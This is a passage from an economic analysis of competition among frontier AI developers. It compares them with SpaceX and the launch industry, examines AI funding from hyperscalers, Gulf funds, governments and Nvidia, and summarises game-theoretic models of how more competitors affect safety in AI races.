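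SpaceX's success also encouraged new companies. Payload lists Rocket Lab, Firefly, Relativity, Stoke and ABL among dozens of launch start-ups, which have raised billions of dollars in venture capital. Rocket Lab, founded in 2006, reached orbit in 2018 with a rocket much smaller than Falcon 9 and is now an established launcher of small satellites. ABL gave up on commercial launches in 2024 and turned to missile defense.

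Blue Origin is the best test of how much a founder's money can do alone. Jeff Bezos founded it in 2000, two years before SpaceX, and said in 2017 that he was selling about $1 billion of Amazon shares a year to pay for it. Bezos was far richer than Musk had been in 2002, but Blue Origin took four times as long as SpaceX to reach orbit, first doing so in January 2025.

None of these entrants has come close to SpaceX's scale. SpaceX launched 165 Falcon 9s in 2025, about 85% of all American orbital launches and almost twice China's total, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX launched 165 Falcon 9 rockets into orbit in 2025* (2026). It also flew 11 of the 12 larger national security missions, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026).

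Kadoa's *SpaceX has launched more mass than the rest of the world combined* (2026) puts SpaceX's cargo in 2025 at 2,330 tonnes and everyone else's at 537 tonnes. Measured by mass, the effective number of launch providers was about 1.5, however the others divided their share. Much of SpaceX's cargo was its own Starlink satellites, so this overstates its share of the launches that other companies could have won. Other satellite operators still depend on SpaceX, though. Canales's *Every Constellation Is Now a Starship Derivative* (2026) argues that a shortage of launches now limits how fast they can build their networks more than a shortage of capital or radio spectrum does, and that their schedules depend on Starship, SpaceX's next rocket.

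Starship is also making the launch business more capital-intensive. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that the company's launch segment spent $3.0 billion on research and development in 2025, mostly for its next generation of rockets. That is ten times what SpaceX spent developing Falcon 9, and without it, the segment would have made a profit instead of losing $657 million. A newcomer can no longer catch the leader just by avoiding waste, because the leader is also spending heavily to improve, as in Sutton's theory.

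### A patient customer and a common floor

SpaceX flew its final demonstration mission for NASA in May 2012, more than two and a half years late. NASA had expected a delay, since new rockets are typically at least 27 months late, and it kept paying as long as SpaceX made progress. NASA also wanted a second supplier, and after dropping Rocketplane Kistler it chose Orbital Sciences, whose deliveries cost about 50% more per kilogram than SpaceX's.

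AI start-ups have no customer like NASA, but they have had less need for one because the average neolab has raised $790 million from investors, about as much as SpaceX spent in its first eight years. NASA could withhold payment until a rocket flew, while neolab investors have no test as clear as reaching orbit.

Safety rules provide a larger contrast. Since 1984, every private American launch company has worked under a federal regulator, now part of the Federal Aviation Administration. Current rules limit each launch to 0.0001 expected public casualties. If each of SpaceX's 165 launches in 2025 had been exactly at the limit, the expected total for the year would have been 0.0165 casualties, or about one every 60 years.

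A new rocket company can't win customers by ignoring this limit, and the older companies don't have to trust it to behave. Adding competitors therefore doesn't weaken the limit, although the total risk still rises with the number of launches. If AI had a similar limit, the number of frontier developers would matter much less for safety. The lesson from the launch industry that best applies to AI is that a government can open a market to newcomers while holding every company to the same standard.

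The safety floor for launches worked partly because engineers can calculate where a rocket's debris might land. A launch also happens at a known place and time, and safety officers can destroy a rocket that leaves its path. Nobody knows how to calculate the expected casualties from releasing an AI model. American launch rules also don't apply to China, which has its own, and spent boosters from its inland sites have fallen near villages. An American floor for AI wouldn't cover Chinese developers either.

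When the third Falcon 1 failed, it destroyed an experimental Pentagon satellite and two smaller payloads, and investors and customers bore the losses. Berger reported that the range's commander said the rocket had stayed within the cleared area and never put people or property at risk. SpaceX knew at once that the flight had failed, and it found the cause and flew again within two months.

A failure in AI can be harder to notice and contain than a failed launch. A company might release a model with a dangerous ability that its tests missed, and if the model is open-weight, the company can't recall the copies. In the earlier example of excess entry, harm to the public could far outweigh duplicated spending. Launch companies do little harm of that kind, so their record is weak evidence about whether it is wise to let many AI companies learn by failing.

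### A target that stood still

SpaceX could enter the launch industry cheaply because its competitors were inefficient and the job hardly changed. Launching a satellite in 2010, when Falcon 9 first flew, required much the same service as in 2002. The cost of the largest AI training runs would grow about 1,100-fold over eight years at the slower of the two measured rates. A founder who took that long to enter, with a budget based on costs at the start, would have roughly a thousandth of the money needed.

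The cheap models from DeepSeek and Magic suggest that AI has some inefficiency for newcomers to exploit. This makes SpaceX a good precedent for followers, who only have to reach a fixed level of ability at a lower cost. SpaceX then became the leader because the incumbents were making little progress. But the leading AI companies are young, compete fiercely for customers, and would lose their own money by being wasteful.

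Frontier AI developers can copy a good idea within months, as they did with reasoning models. In the launch industry, no other company landed an orbital rocket's booster until Blue Origin did in November 2025, almost ten years after SpaceX. Rivals could watch SpaceX's landings on video, but they still had to design, build and fly new rockets to match them.

An AI newcomer could repeat SpaceX's rise if it found a much better method that the leaders couldn't copy for years. SSI is making a similar bet. But its method would have to stay secret even as researchers changed jobs, and competitors could start distilling SSI's model once the company released it.

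## Does funding stop when returns fail?

NASA tolerated SpaceX's delays but dropped Rocketplane Kistler when that company couldn't raise its share of the money. The free-entry argument depends on AI's funders also stopping at some point. In the example market, seven companies enter and an eighth stays out because it would lose money. If a funder has a reason to pay other than financial returns, the eighth company can enter anyway.

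AI has several funders that may keep paying when returns fail. Hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, can fund it from their other businesses. Gulf states want income that doesn't depend on oil, many governments want a domestic supplier, and Nvidia wants customers for its chips. But any of these funders could run short of money or lose patience.

### Hyperscalers and the businesses they are protecting

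*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how much four of these companies plan to spend on data centers, chips and other equipment. The 2025 figures below come from company accounts.

| Company | Capital spending in 2025 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $128bn | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet (Google) | $91bn | $175bn–$185bn | $195bn–$205bn |
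| Meta | $72bn | $115bn–$135bn | $135bn–$145bn |
| Microsoft | $118bn | over $140bn (estimate) | $170bn |
| Total | about $410bn | about $640bn | $720bn–$740bn |

Not all of this goes to AI. Amazon's plan also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). But AI accounts for most of the increase, and it has used up more than two-thirds of four very profitable companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending. Their combined total fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion a year later.

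Amazon has the largest cash shortfall. Its operations brought in $168.3 billion in the year to September 2026, but its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion (Amazon, 2026). Alphabet spent 121% of its operating cash flow on equipment in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that the company sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of shares in those three months. That is four and a half times its $9.1 billion shortfall, so Alphabet was also raising money for later spending.

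The four companies and Oracle sold about $121 billion of bonds in 2025, three times as much as in 2020, according to Fortune (2026). This year Amazon alone has sold about $63 billion, Alphabet $45 billion, and Meta and Oracle $25 billion each, according to 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026). Alphabet also found buyers for a 100-year bond, according to Quartz (2026).

Lenders have reason to be relaxed because the hyperscalers' yearly earnings have risen by $323 billion since late 2024, almost as much as their debt, which has risen by $365 billion. But those earnings are before depreciation, which matters because Alphabet expects its servers to last about six years. A company that issues a 100-year bond to buy servers will have to replace them long before the bond falls due.

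Companies spend heavily on AI before the returns are clear partly because they fear losing their existing businesses. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google's search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, and that some investors worry AI is eating into it. The division that includes search and YouTube makes about $157 billion a year in operating profit. If the division is worth ten times that, and having its own frontier models makes Google ten percentage points less likely to lose it, Alphabet would come out ahead even if the models themselves lost nearly $157 billion.

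That is a motive to keep paying after AI's own returns have failed, but if search collapsed anyway, Alphabet would lose the profits that pay for the models. Shareholders can object before that happens. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its October results, their worst day ever, and Amazon's fell about 7% after its own. Other shareholders have less power at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, and at Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control about half. Managers at Amazon and Microsoft don't have that protection.

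The hyperscalers also own parts of the labs they supply. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) recorded $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains, mainly on its stake in Anthropic. A fall in Anthropic's value would reverse these paper gains, which gives Amazon another reason to want Anthropic to stay well funded.

### Oil money

Sovereign wealth funds invest a state's savings. The Gulf funds want income from sources other than oil. They also want data centers in their own countries and a relationship with the companies that make the best models.

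| Fund | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Joined the $6.6bn round of October 2024 | Co-led the $30bn round of February 2026 | Joined the rounds of December 2024 and January 2026 |
| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | – | Joined the $13bn round of September 2025 | Joined the rounds of December 2024 and January 2026 |
| Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) | – | – | $3bn in early 2026, since converted into SpaceX shares |

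The sizes of most of these investments are not public. Humain's $3 billion would pay for less than three weeks of SpaceX's recent AI capital spending, so the Gulf funds matter more as part of a large group of investors than as investors that any one lab depends on.

Some of the deals come with data centers in the investor's home country. MGX is a founding investor in Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture, which has an Emirati branch, and Humain and xAI announced a data center in Saudi Arabia. A fund can accept a lower return on its shares if the investment also helps build a domestic industry.

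Anthropic's case shows how hard this money is to refuse. The company ruled out Saudi buyers in 2024 when the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares. In July 2025, Amodei told staff in a memo that *Wired* published that Anthropic would seek Gulf investment. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, but thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without the money when rivals were taking it. He wanted the investors to have no control over the company, but a large shareholder can have influence without formal control if the company expects to need more money later.

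Oil states do cut projects that cost too much. PIF wrote down its giant construction projects by about $8 billion at the end of 2024 and has since scaled back The Line, a planned city in the desert. If PIF can scale back a city it has promoted for years, it could also give up on an AI lab. Oil prices were high this autumn, which should help the Gulf funds as long as their countries can export oil.

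### National champions

One reason for governments to pay became much easier to explain in June 2026, when the United States required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it turned the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The models came back within weeks, but no ally could be sure it wouldn't lose access again.

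They also think most countries can't solve the problem by training their own frontier models. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and the cost of leading keeps multiplying. They recommend cheaper protection, such as running open-weight models on domestic computers and sharing capacity with neighbours.

The amounts governments have spent are mostly consistent with this advice. France's national champion, Mistral, depends mainly on private money, though it has support from the state investment bank Bpifrance and contracts with the French armed forces. When it raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, €1.3 billion came from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines. The whole round would cover about 16 days of compute for a leading AI company that spends $45 billion a year on it.

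South Korea's programme is smaller but tougher in that it eliminates teams along the way. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to build Korean models from scratch, with a budget of about 530 billion won ($390 million) through 2027. It planned to test them every six months and finish with two. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's biggest internet company, and the AI unit of the games company NC. Naver's model had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen, which counted against it because the models were supposed to be independent. Dropping Naver shows that the government isn't funding companies regardless of results, although the ministry did reopen a place for a new team.

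China has spent more, and its rules for state investors are more forgiving. In January 2025 it set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). That month, the State Council also told government funds to tolerate normal investment risks and not to judge managers on a loss in a single project or a single year. City governments invest too. In March 2025, Z.ai raised about 1.8 billion yuan (roughly $250 million) from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. That was more than Z.ai spent on research compute in the year to mid-2025.

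State money can cover a large part of the costs of a lab with Z.ai's budget, but almost no government outside the two producer countries has offered enough to make a significant difference to a company trying to lead. Public funding is therefore more likely to add followers than leaders. Voters and finance ministries also limit this funding, since the cost of staying near the frontier is growing much faster than any public budget.

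### Nvidia's customers and Nvidia's money

Nvidia invests in companies that buy its chips. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which at the same time promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia chips. In February 2026 it committed $30 billion to OpenAI. It has also backed xAI, Mistral and Thinking Machines, and its investment in SSI gave SSI access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. Sutskever said in Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) that "having access to a big Nvidia computer" will let SSI scale up its research.

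Suppose Nvidia invests $5 billion in a lab that spends all of it on Nvidia chips. The chips usually cost Nvidia about 25 cents to produce per dollar of sales, so it gets about $3.75 billion back as gross profit. Its net cost for the shares is then about $1.25 billion, and it breaks even if they are worth a quarter of what it paid, a price at which an ordinary investor in the same round would have lost 75%.

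The benefit disappears if Nvidia could have sold the same chips to somebody else. The investment then brings in no additional sales, and only the return on the shares can justify it. Chips are scarce in late 2026, so Nvidia's investments are probably less of a subsidy now than they look. They would become a subsidy in a slump, when unsold chips piled up and each new customer was worth more. In principle, Nvidia could therefore invest more when other funders invest less.

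A supplier that funds its customers may not be able to keep doing so when returns fail, because its customers tend to get into trouble at the same time, and the supplier with them. In the telecom boom of the 1990s, the equipment maker Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young network company that bought its equipment. By 2001 Lucent's own sales were falling. It refused Winstar further credit, and Winstar went bankrupt that April. Nvidia has already shown some caution about its first plan, announced in September 2025, to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI.

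Nvidia has a further reason to want more AI companies. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Google now sells complete systems built from its chips to others. If a few hyperscalers did all AI training, they could bargain hard with Nvidia or stop buying from it. Newcomers that depend on Nvidia make such concentration less likely, even if they never make a profit.

### The soft budget constraint

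The economist János Kornai found a much more extreme version of this in the state-owned factories of socialist Hungary. A firm has a hard budget constraint if it must cover its costs from its sales or close, and a soft one if it expects somebody else to cover its losses with subsidies, cheap loans or tax relief. In *Economics of Shortage* (1980), Kornai explained that managers who expect a rescue start too many projects and worry too little about cost, long before any rescue happens.

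Funders can end up in this position without meaning to. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin published the standard explanation in 1995. Suppose a lab needs $1 billion now and another $1 billion later, and will then be worth $1.5 billion. No investor who knew this would put in the first billion. But once the first billion is spent, the second buys something worth $1.5 billion, so the investor pays it. A founder who foresees this has little reason to be frank about the total cost at the beginning.

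A government can more easily refuse to rescue a company that has competitors. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee some of the industry's borrowing. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", because the country had at least five major frontier companies and others would replace one that failed. A government with only one frontier company can't make that argument, so the company can more reasonably expect a rescue.

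The earlier entry example can show what happens to the number of companies. Each pays F = $10 billion to enter, and A²/F is 64. If a funder bears a fraction s of every company's entry cost without seeking a return, each company has to recover only (1 − s)F, and they keep entering until

(n + 1)² = 64/(1 − s).

When s is 36%, the right-hand side is 100, so nine companies enter instead of seven.

| Share of the entry cost the funder bears | Companies | Funder's bill | Total value after all costs |
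|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | $0 | $245bn |
| 21% | 8 | $17bn | $236bn |
| 36% | 9 | $32bn | $227bn |
| 50% | 10 | $50bn | $217bn |
| 75% | 15 | $113bn | $169bn |

With nine companies, customers gain about $14 billion from lower prices, but the funder pays $32 billion. A subsidy of less than about 21% adds no companies and only makes the seven more profitable.

A funder can provide a 36% subsidy without noticing. An investor who pays the whole entry cost, waits seven years and accepts an expected return of 8% a year has given up about 36% of the money by the standards of an investor who requires 15%. Many state funds would accept 8%.

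The result also depends on who gets the money. If only three companies receive the subsidy, the market still settles at seven, because an eighth company would have to enter without a subsidy and would lose money. The three subsidised companies take places that others would have filled. Most of what Nvidia and the Gulf funds have put into AI labs went to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which would probably have found other investors. The smaller sums to companies such as SSI, Mistral and Z.ai are more likely to have added a competitor.

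(Kornai's firms had it easier than this, since nobody had told them in advance how much of their losses the state would cover. A fixed 36% is a subsidy. A truly soft constraint would have no stated limit, and the number of entrants would depend on what founders believed.)

### The autumn sell-off

Investors became much more nervous in the autumn of 2026. 24/7 Wall St. reported that the PHLX index of chip shares lost about a quarter of its value over October and November. If AI funding depended on market confidence, some of it should have stopped.

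The companies with the largest spending plans barely changed them. In late October Amazon and Alphabet kept their plans for 2026, and Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion, about 3%, because other companies were late in delivering capacity it had ordered. The companies also expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. Alphabet would find it hard to stop quickly in any case, because it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September.

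New labs kept raising money too. Mirendil announced its $1 billion round in November, and Discovery Loop announced its $1.2 billion round on December 2. Anthropic held the largest share sale in history between the two announcements. Investors may have agreed to both private rounds before prices fell. Discovery Loop only began in August, but that still left about two months of calmer markets in which investors could have agreed to its round. Thinking Machines still hasn't announced the round it was seeking in September. It may be having trouble, or large rounds may take that long.

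Weaker borrowers have felt the change. *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* (董, 2026) reports that cloud companies and data center developers had sold nearly $368 billion of bonds by late October, more than six times as much as a year earlier, and that buyers were starting to ask for better terms. Some developers were paying 7.2% on bonds with investment-grade ratings. Bonds of CoreWeave, which rents computing power to companies such as Meta, fell sharply, and insurance against default became much more expensive even for the debt of Meta and Oracle. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) suggests that credit may determine the pace of the build-out. If so, companies that depend on borrowing will have to slow down first, which would leave the market to profitable companies and to newcomers whose backers are willing to wait for returns.

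But the sell-off was a poor test of what happens when returns fail, because returns hadn't failed. In the third quarter, cloud revenue grew 39% at Amazon and 48% at Microsoft, and more than doubled at Google. The sell-off came from investors paying less for future profits. The hyperscalers also set out their plans in late October, before the worst of the sell-off in November, and won't revise them until early 2027.

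Private funding can take a long time to react to falling share prices. American technology shares peaked in March 2000, but venture capitalists still invested a record amount that year, about $105 billion. Their investment fell to roughly $40 billion the following year. We would therefore expect two months of steady funding in 2026 whether or not a collapse is coming.

The returns on much of today's spending will take even longer to judge. Matsuoka calculates that demand for AI output, measured in tokens, would have to double every year for four years to keep all the planned data centers solvent. Companies are now signing contracts for the riskiest ones, due in 2028 and 2029, so if demand falls short, funders will find out after they have paid.

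### When money can't buy more chips

Shortages may slow entry even if funders stay patient. Microsoft spent less than it had planned because capacity wasn't ready, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Matsuoka reports that contract prices for ordinary memory chips rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. Memory now makes up 40% to 50% of the cost of an AI chip's parts. New factories won't help much until 2027 or 2028, and managers at the memory maker SK Hynix have warned that the shortage could last until 2030. Nearly every data center site is also short of electricity.

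Soft money has a different effect in a chip shortage than in the entry example. If the supply of chips is fixed and funders together offer 10% more, the price of chips rises by 10% and total computing power stays the same. A subsidised newcomer can still get started, but only with chips that another company would have used. The subsidy then spreads the same computing power over more companies, each with less, and may leave some of them unable to reach the frontier.

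The chip shortage also makes access to chips more valuable than money. Any large fund could have invested $5 billion in SSI, but Nvidia could also promise it chips. While the shortage lasts, this gives one supplier considerable influence over which newcomers can try to compete.

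## Does each added competitor make a race more dangerous?

Patient funders can keep more companies in AI than profits alone would support. Whether this makes AI more dangerous depends on how the companies react to one another, which researchers have studied mostly through mathematical models. An extra competitor usually raises the risk in these models. The reasons differ between models, and some fit AI companies better than others.

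### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Once a team has won, the risk of disaster depends only on that team's level of safety, because its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

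A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds an AI that works. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team can add at most 1 to its score by being reckless. If μ is 5, differences in capability usually matter more than that. If μ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat a careful strong one just by dropping its precautions.

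Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, enmity is 0.5, and each team knows the other's capability. If the stronger team took full precautions, the weaker one could win with a safety level of just under 0.8. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.8 to it, compared with 0.5 if it let the stronger team win. The stronger team therefore has to cut its safety until the weaker one no longer wants to overtake it.

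To win, the weaker team always has to accept 0.2 less safety than the stronger one. If the stronger team's safety is s, the weaker team gets about s − 0.2 by winning and 0.5s by losing. These are equal when s is 0.4. The stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

With this much information, the winner's safety is always the gap between the top two teams divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the gap in the example were 0.1, the chance of disaster would be 80%. If it were 0.5 or more, the leader could choose complete safety.

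Teams that know less can't respond to the actual gap. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1), again capped at 1. If no team knows even its own capability, they all choose s = μ/(en). Each team then has a 1/n chance of winning, so adding teams gives each one less reason to worry about the safety of an AI it probably won't build.

With enmity at 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

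| Importance of capability | Teams | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| μ = 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| μ = 2 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| μ = 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| μ = 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

When every team's capability is public, a race with five teams is always more dangerous than a race with two, because the top two teams tend to be closer in capability when more teams are drawn from the same range. The average gap between first and second is μ/(n + 1), the same formula as in the earlier example of companies' lead times.

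If each team knows only its own capability, five teams are safer than two at this level of enmity once μ passes about 3.8. Only weak teams cut safety when capability matters that much, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Armstrong and colleagues don't treat this as a good reason to split teams up, since the new teams would have to stay ignorant of one another's capabilities.

More information often raises the risk. With two teams and μ at 5, the risk rises from zero to 3% when teams learn their own capability and to 10% when they also learn each other's. A strong team that can't see its rivals will assume it is probably well ahead and take precautions, but it will cut them if it sees a rival just behind. At μ = 1, though, public information is safer than private, because even strong teams take large risks when they can't see their rivals. If they could, some would find that they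 had a comfortable lead and could take more care.

### Luck, time and the value of knowing

The highest score always wins in that model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its model, each of two states has a chance of winning that depends on the gap between their scores and on how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 gives the stronger state a 55% chance if the decisiveness parameter is 1, and a 73% chance if it is 5.

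More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety raises the chance of winning by more. Public information is now safer than private information unless the race is very decisive, so the warning about too much information depends heavily on the assumption that a tiny lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser affect the chance of disaster, and found that the danger rises with the loser's share of that influence, since each side then suffers from the other's carelessness.

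Information can also help rivals hold back together. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances more slowly than the firms can at top speed, and once the leader gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible.

Suppose two evenly matched firms would each see profits grow by 10% a year if both raced and by 5% if both advanced only as fast as safety knowledge. They are better off holding back only if racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 5% a year. Because they count only their own profits, a 3% yearly chance of catastrophe wouldn't slow them down. At intermediate risks, either racing or restraint can last, and the model rules out a permanent race only at high risks.

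Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and can't respond to each other, so they can't use information in this way. AI companies release several models a year, which makes the repeated version more realistic, at least until one of them expects the next model to decide the race.

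Safety research can also backfire. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines two states that can deploy a powerful technology now or wait until they understand it better. Suppose a cautious version has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a faster version has a 40% chance, so the leader chooses the cautious one. If researchers halve the faster version's risk, the leader may switch to it, raising the overall risk from 10% to 20%. If they cut it to 5% instead, everyone is safer even if the leader switches. Better safety is more likely to help when enmity between the states is high, because they are then more likely to be using the dangerous version already.

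These three models have only two competitors, so they can't show what a third would do.

### What happens when the number grows

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which teams imitate whichever behaviour is most successful. Unsafe teams work s times as fast as safe ones but have a probability p of a setback that wipes out their gains. If the race is short and the prize large, the teams all do better if they are safe when p is above 1 − 1/s. But with two teams, unsafe behaviour still spreads unless p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, unsafe behaviour therefore spreads against the teams' common interest when p is between 33% and 78%.

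Han and colleagues found that having more teams mainly changes the upper limit. If tied teams split the prize equally, the limit for N teams works out at

1 − 1/(s × N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)),

which is 88% for three teams and 94% for five. The dangerous range widens because each of five safe teams expects only a fifth of the prize, while a lone unsafe team can take all of it. In a long race, where yearly income matters more than the final prize, this temptation is much weaker.

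The most detailed recent model, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), covers how fast companies develop AI when their safety effort is held fixed. It starts with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on capability research. Reaching the more advanced AI earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but slower progress leaves more time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

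| Labs | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, with an early arrival half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that three labs would spend half their compute on capability research, so the risks in the table aren't forecasts. The comparisons between rows are more informative. Removing one of three labs lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, and making an early arrival half as decisive lowers it by 26. A policy that reduced the advantage of being first could therefore lower the risk as much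 as one that kept a competitor out.

The increase in risk from two labs to four comes mainly from each lab taking less account of the danger it creates. Gan assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed stays the same however many labs there are, so each of two labs is responsible for half the danger and each of four for only a quarter. The temptation to win changes little. On Gan's figures, the better odds from arriving a month earlier raise a lab's expected payoff by about 2.3% with two labs, 2.5% with three and 2.4% with four.

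If every lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, adding labs can make each one slow down. In the cases Gan calculated, with up to five labs, the total risk still rises because something can go wrong at more labs. This version seems closer to a new company training its own frontier model, though two companies with very similar models might share many dangers.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They assume the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and find that dividing it among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects to lose more than it gains from building AGI. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a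 catastrophe caused by a rival, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

If there are fewer firms than that number, giving each one more resources can make AGI safer when it arrives, because the firms spend some of the resources on safety. Above that number, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Abundant capital could therefore be harmless, or even helpful, in an industry of three firms and harmful in an industry of ten, though the paper's critical number can't be determined from any real market.

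It is odd to assume a fixed pool of money, since new labs have brought tens of billions of dollars with them. The assumption fits chips better while they are scarce, because each additional lab then leaves the others with less computing power for safety work.

### When rivals compete on safety or wait

Competition can also lead firms to invest more in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that depend on a common provider but can also invest in safety themselves. Competing firms try to outdo each other's safety investments, and generally invest more than would be best for society. But competition also cuts the profits that pay for those investments, so adding competition can raise or lower safety spending. This analysis fits problems that customers notice, such as an AI model leaking their data. Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against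 a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

Firms may also hold back to let another firm find out whether a product is safe. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can release a new technology immediately or test it for longer. The first to release wins a larger market share, but its release also reveals whether the technology is safe. If the firms use very similar technology and private testing is unreliable, each may wait to learn from the other. If private testing is reliable and being first is valuable enough, both release too early, and this is more likely the more similar their technologies are.

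Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further harm, which is why waiting for a rival to go first works in their model. A company can withdraw a chatbot that insults its users, but it can't recall an open-weight model. A sufficiently bad first release might also kill everyone before rivals could learn from it.

### Two close rivals or seven scattered ones

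In Armstrong and colleagues' public case, the number of teams affects safety only through the gap between the first two. At an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 80% with two teams 0.1 apart, but 20% with seven teams if the leader is 0.4 ahead of the second. Adding an eighth team near the bottom changes nothing, but adding one just behind the leader can make the leader drop most of its precautions.

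How badly the companies want to win matters just as much. If enmity fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the two close teams would double their safety, and at zero, even tied teams would take full precautions. AI companies lose less by coming second if the winner's lead lasts only months than if the winner controls the technology permanently.

A small gap is dangerous only if hurrying can turn it into a lead. Gan considers the extreme case where every lab publishes its capability research immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up all the others, so a self-interested lab would weigh the whole danger. The labs would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real labs would still withhold some results or publish them late, which would bring back part of the race.

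Laggards are harder to predict. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a laggard waits if it is far behind or only moderately hostile, and the danger then grows if it catches up. But a capable and very hostile laggard may gamble on an unsafe version because it has no other way to win, and in that case the danger falls if it catches up. A company a year behind the frontier might therefore stop competing for the lead and sell cheap models, and closing the gap would make it more dangerous. A company two months behind might skip its tests, though it could become less dangerous if it caught up.

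*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested some of this with people. Participants played in pairs and chose repeatedly between a safe move and an unsafe one that took them 1.5 times as far and immediately paid more. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every round. Unsafe moves increased the chance that a winner would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

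Participants who were behind tended to choose the unsafe move more often. Across 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the clearest pattern was imitation, with the odds of an unsafe move nearly twice as high after a rival had made one. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned hypotheses had failed. Neither raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% nor participants' general willingness to take risks made a significant difference. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses.

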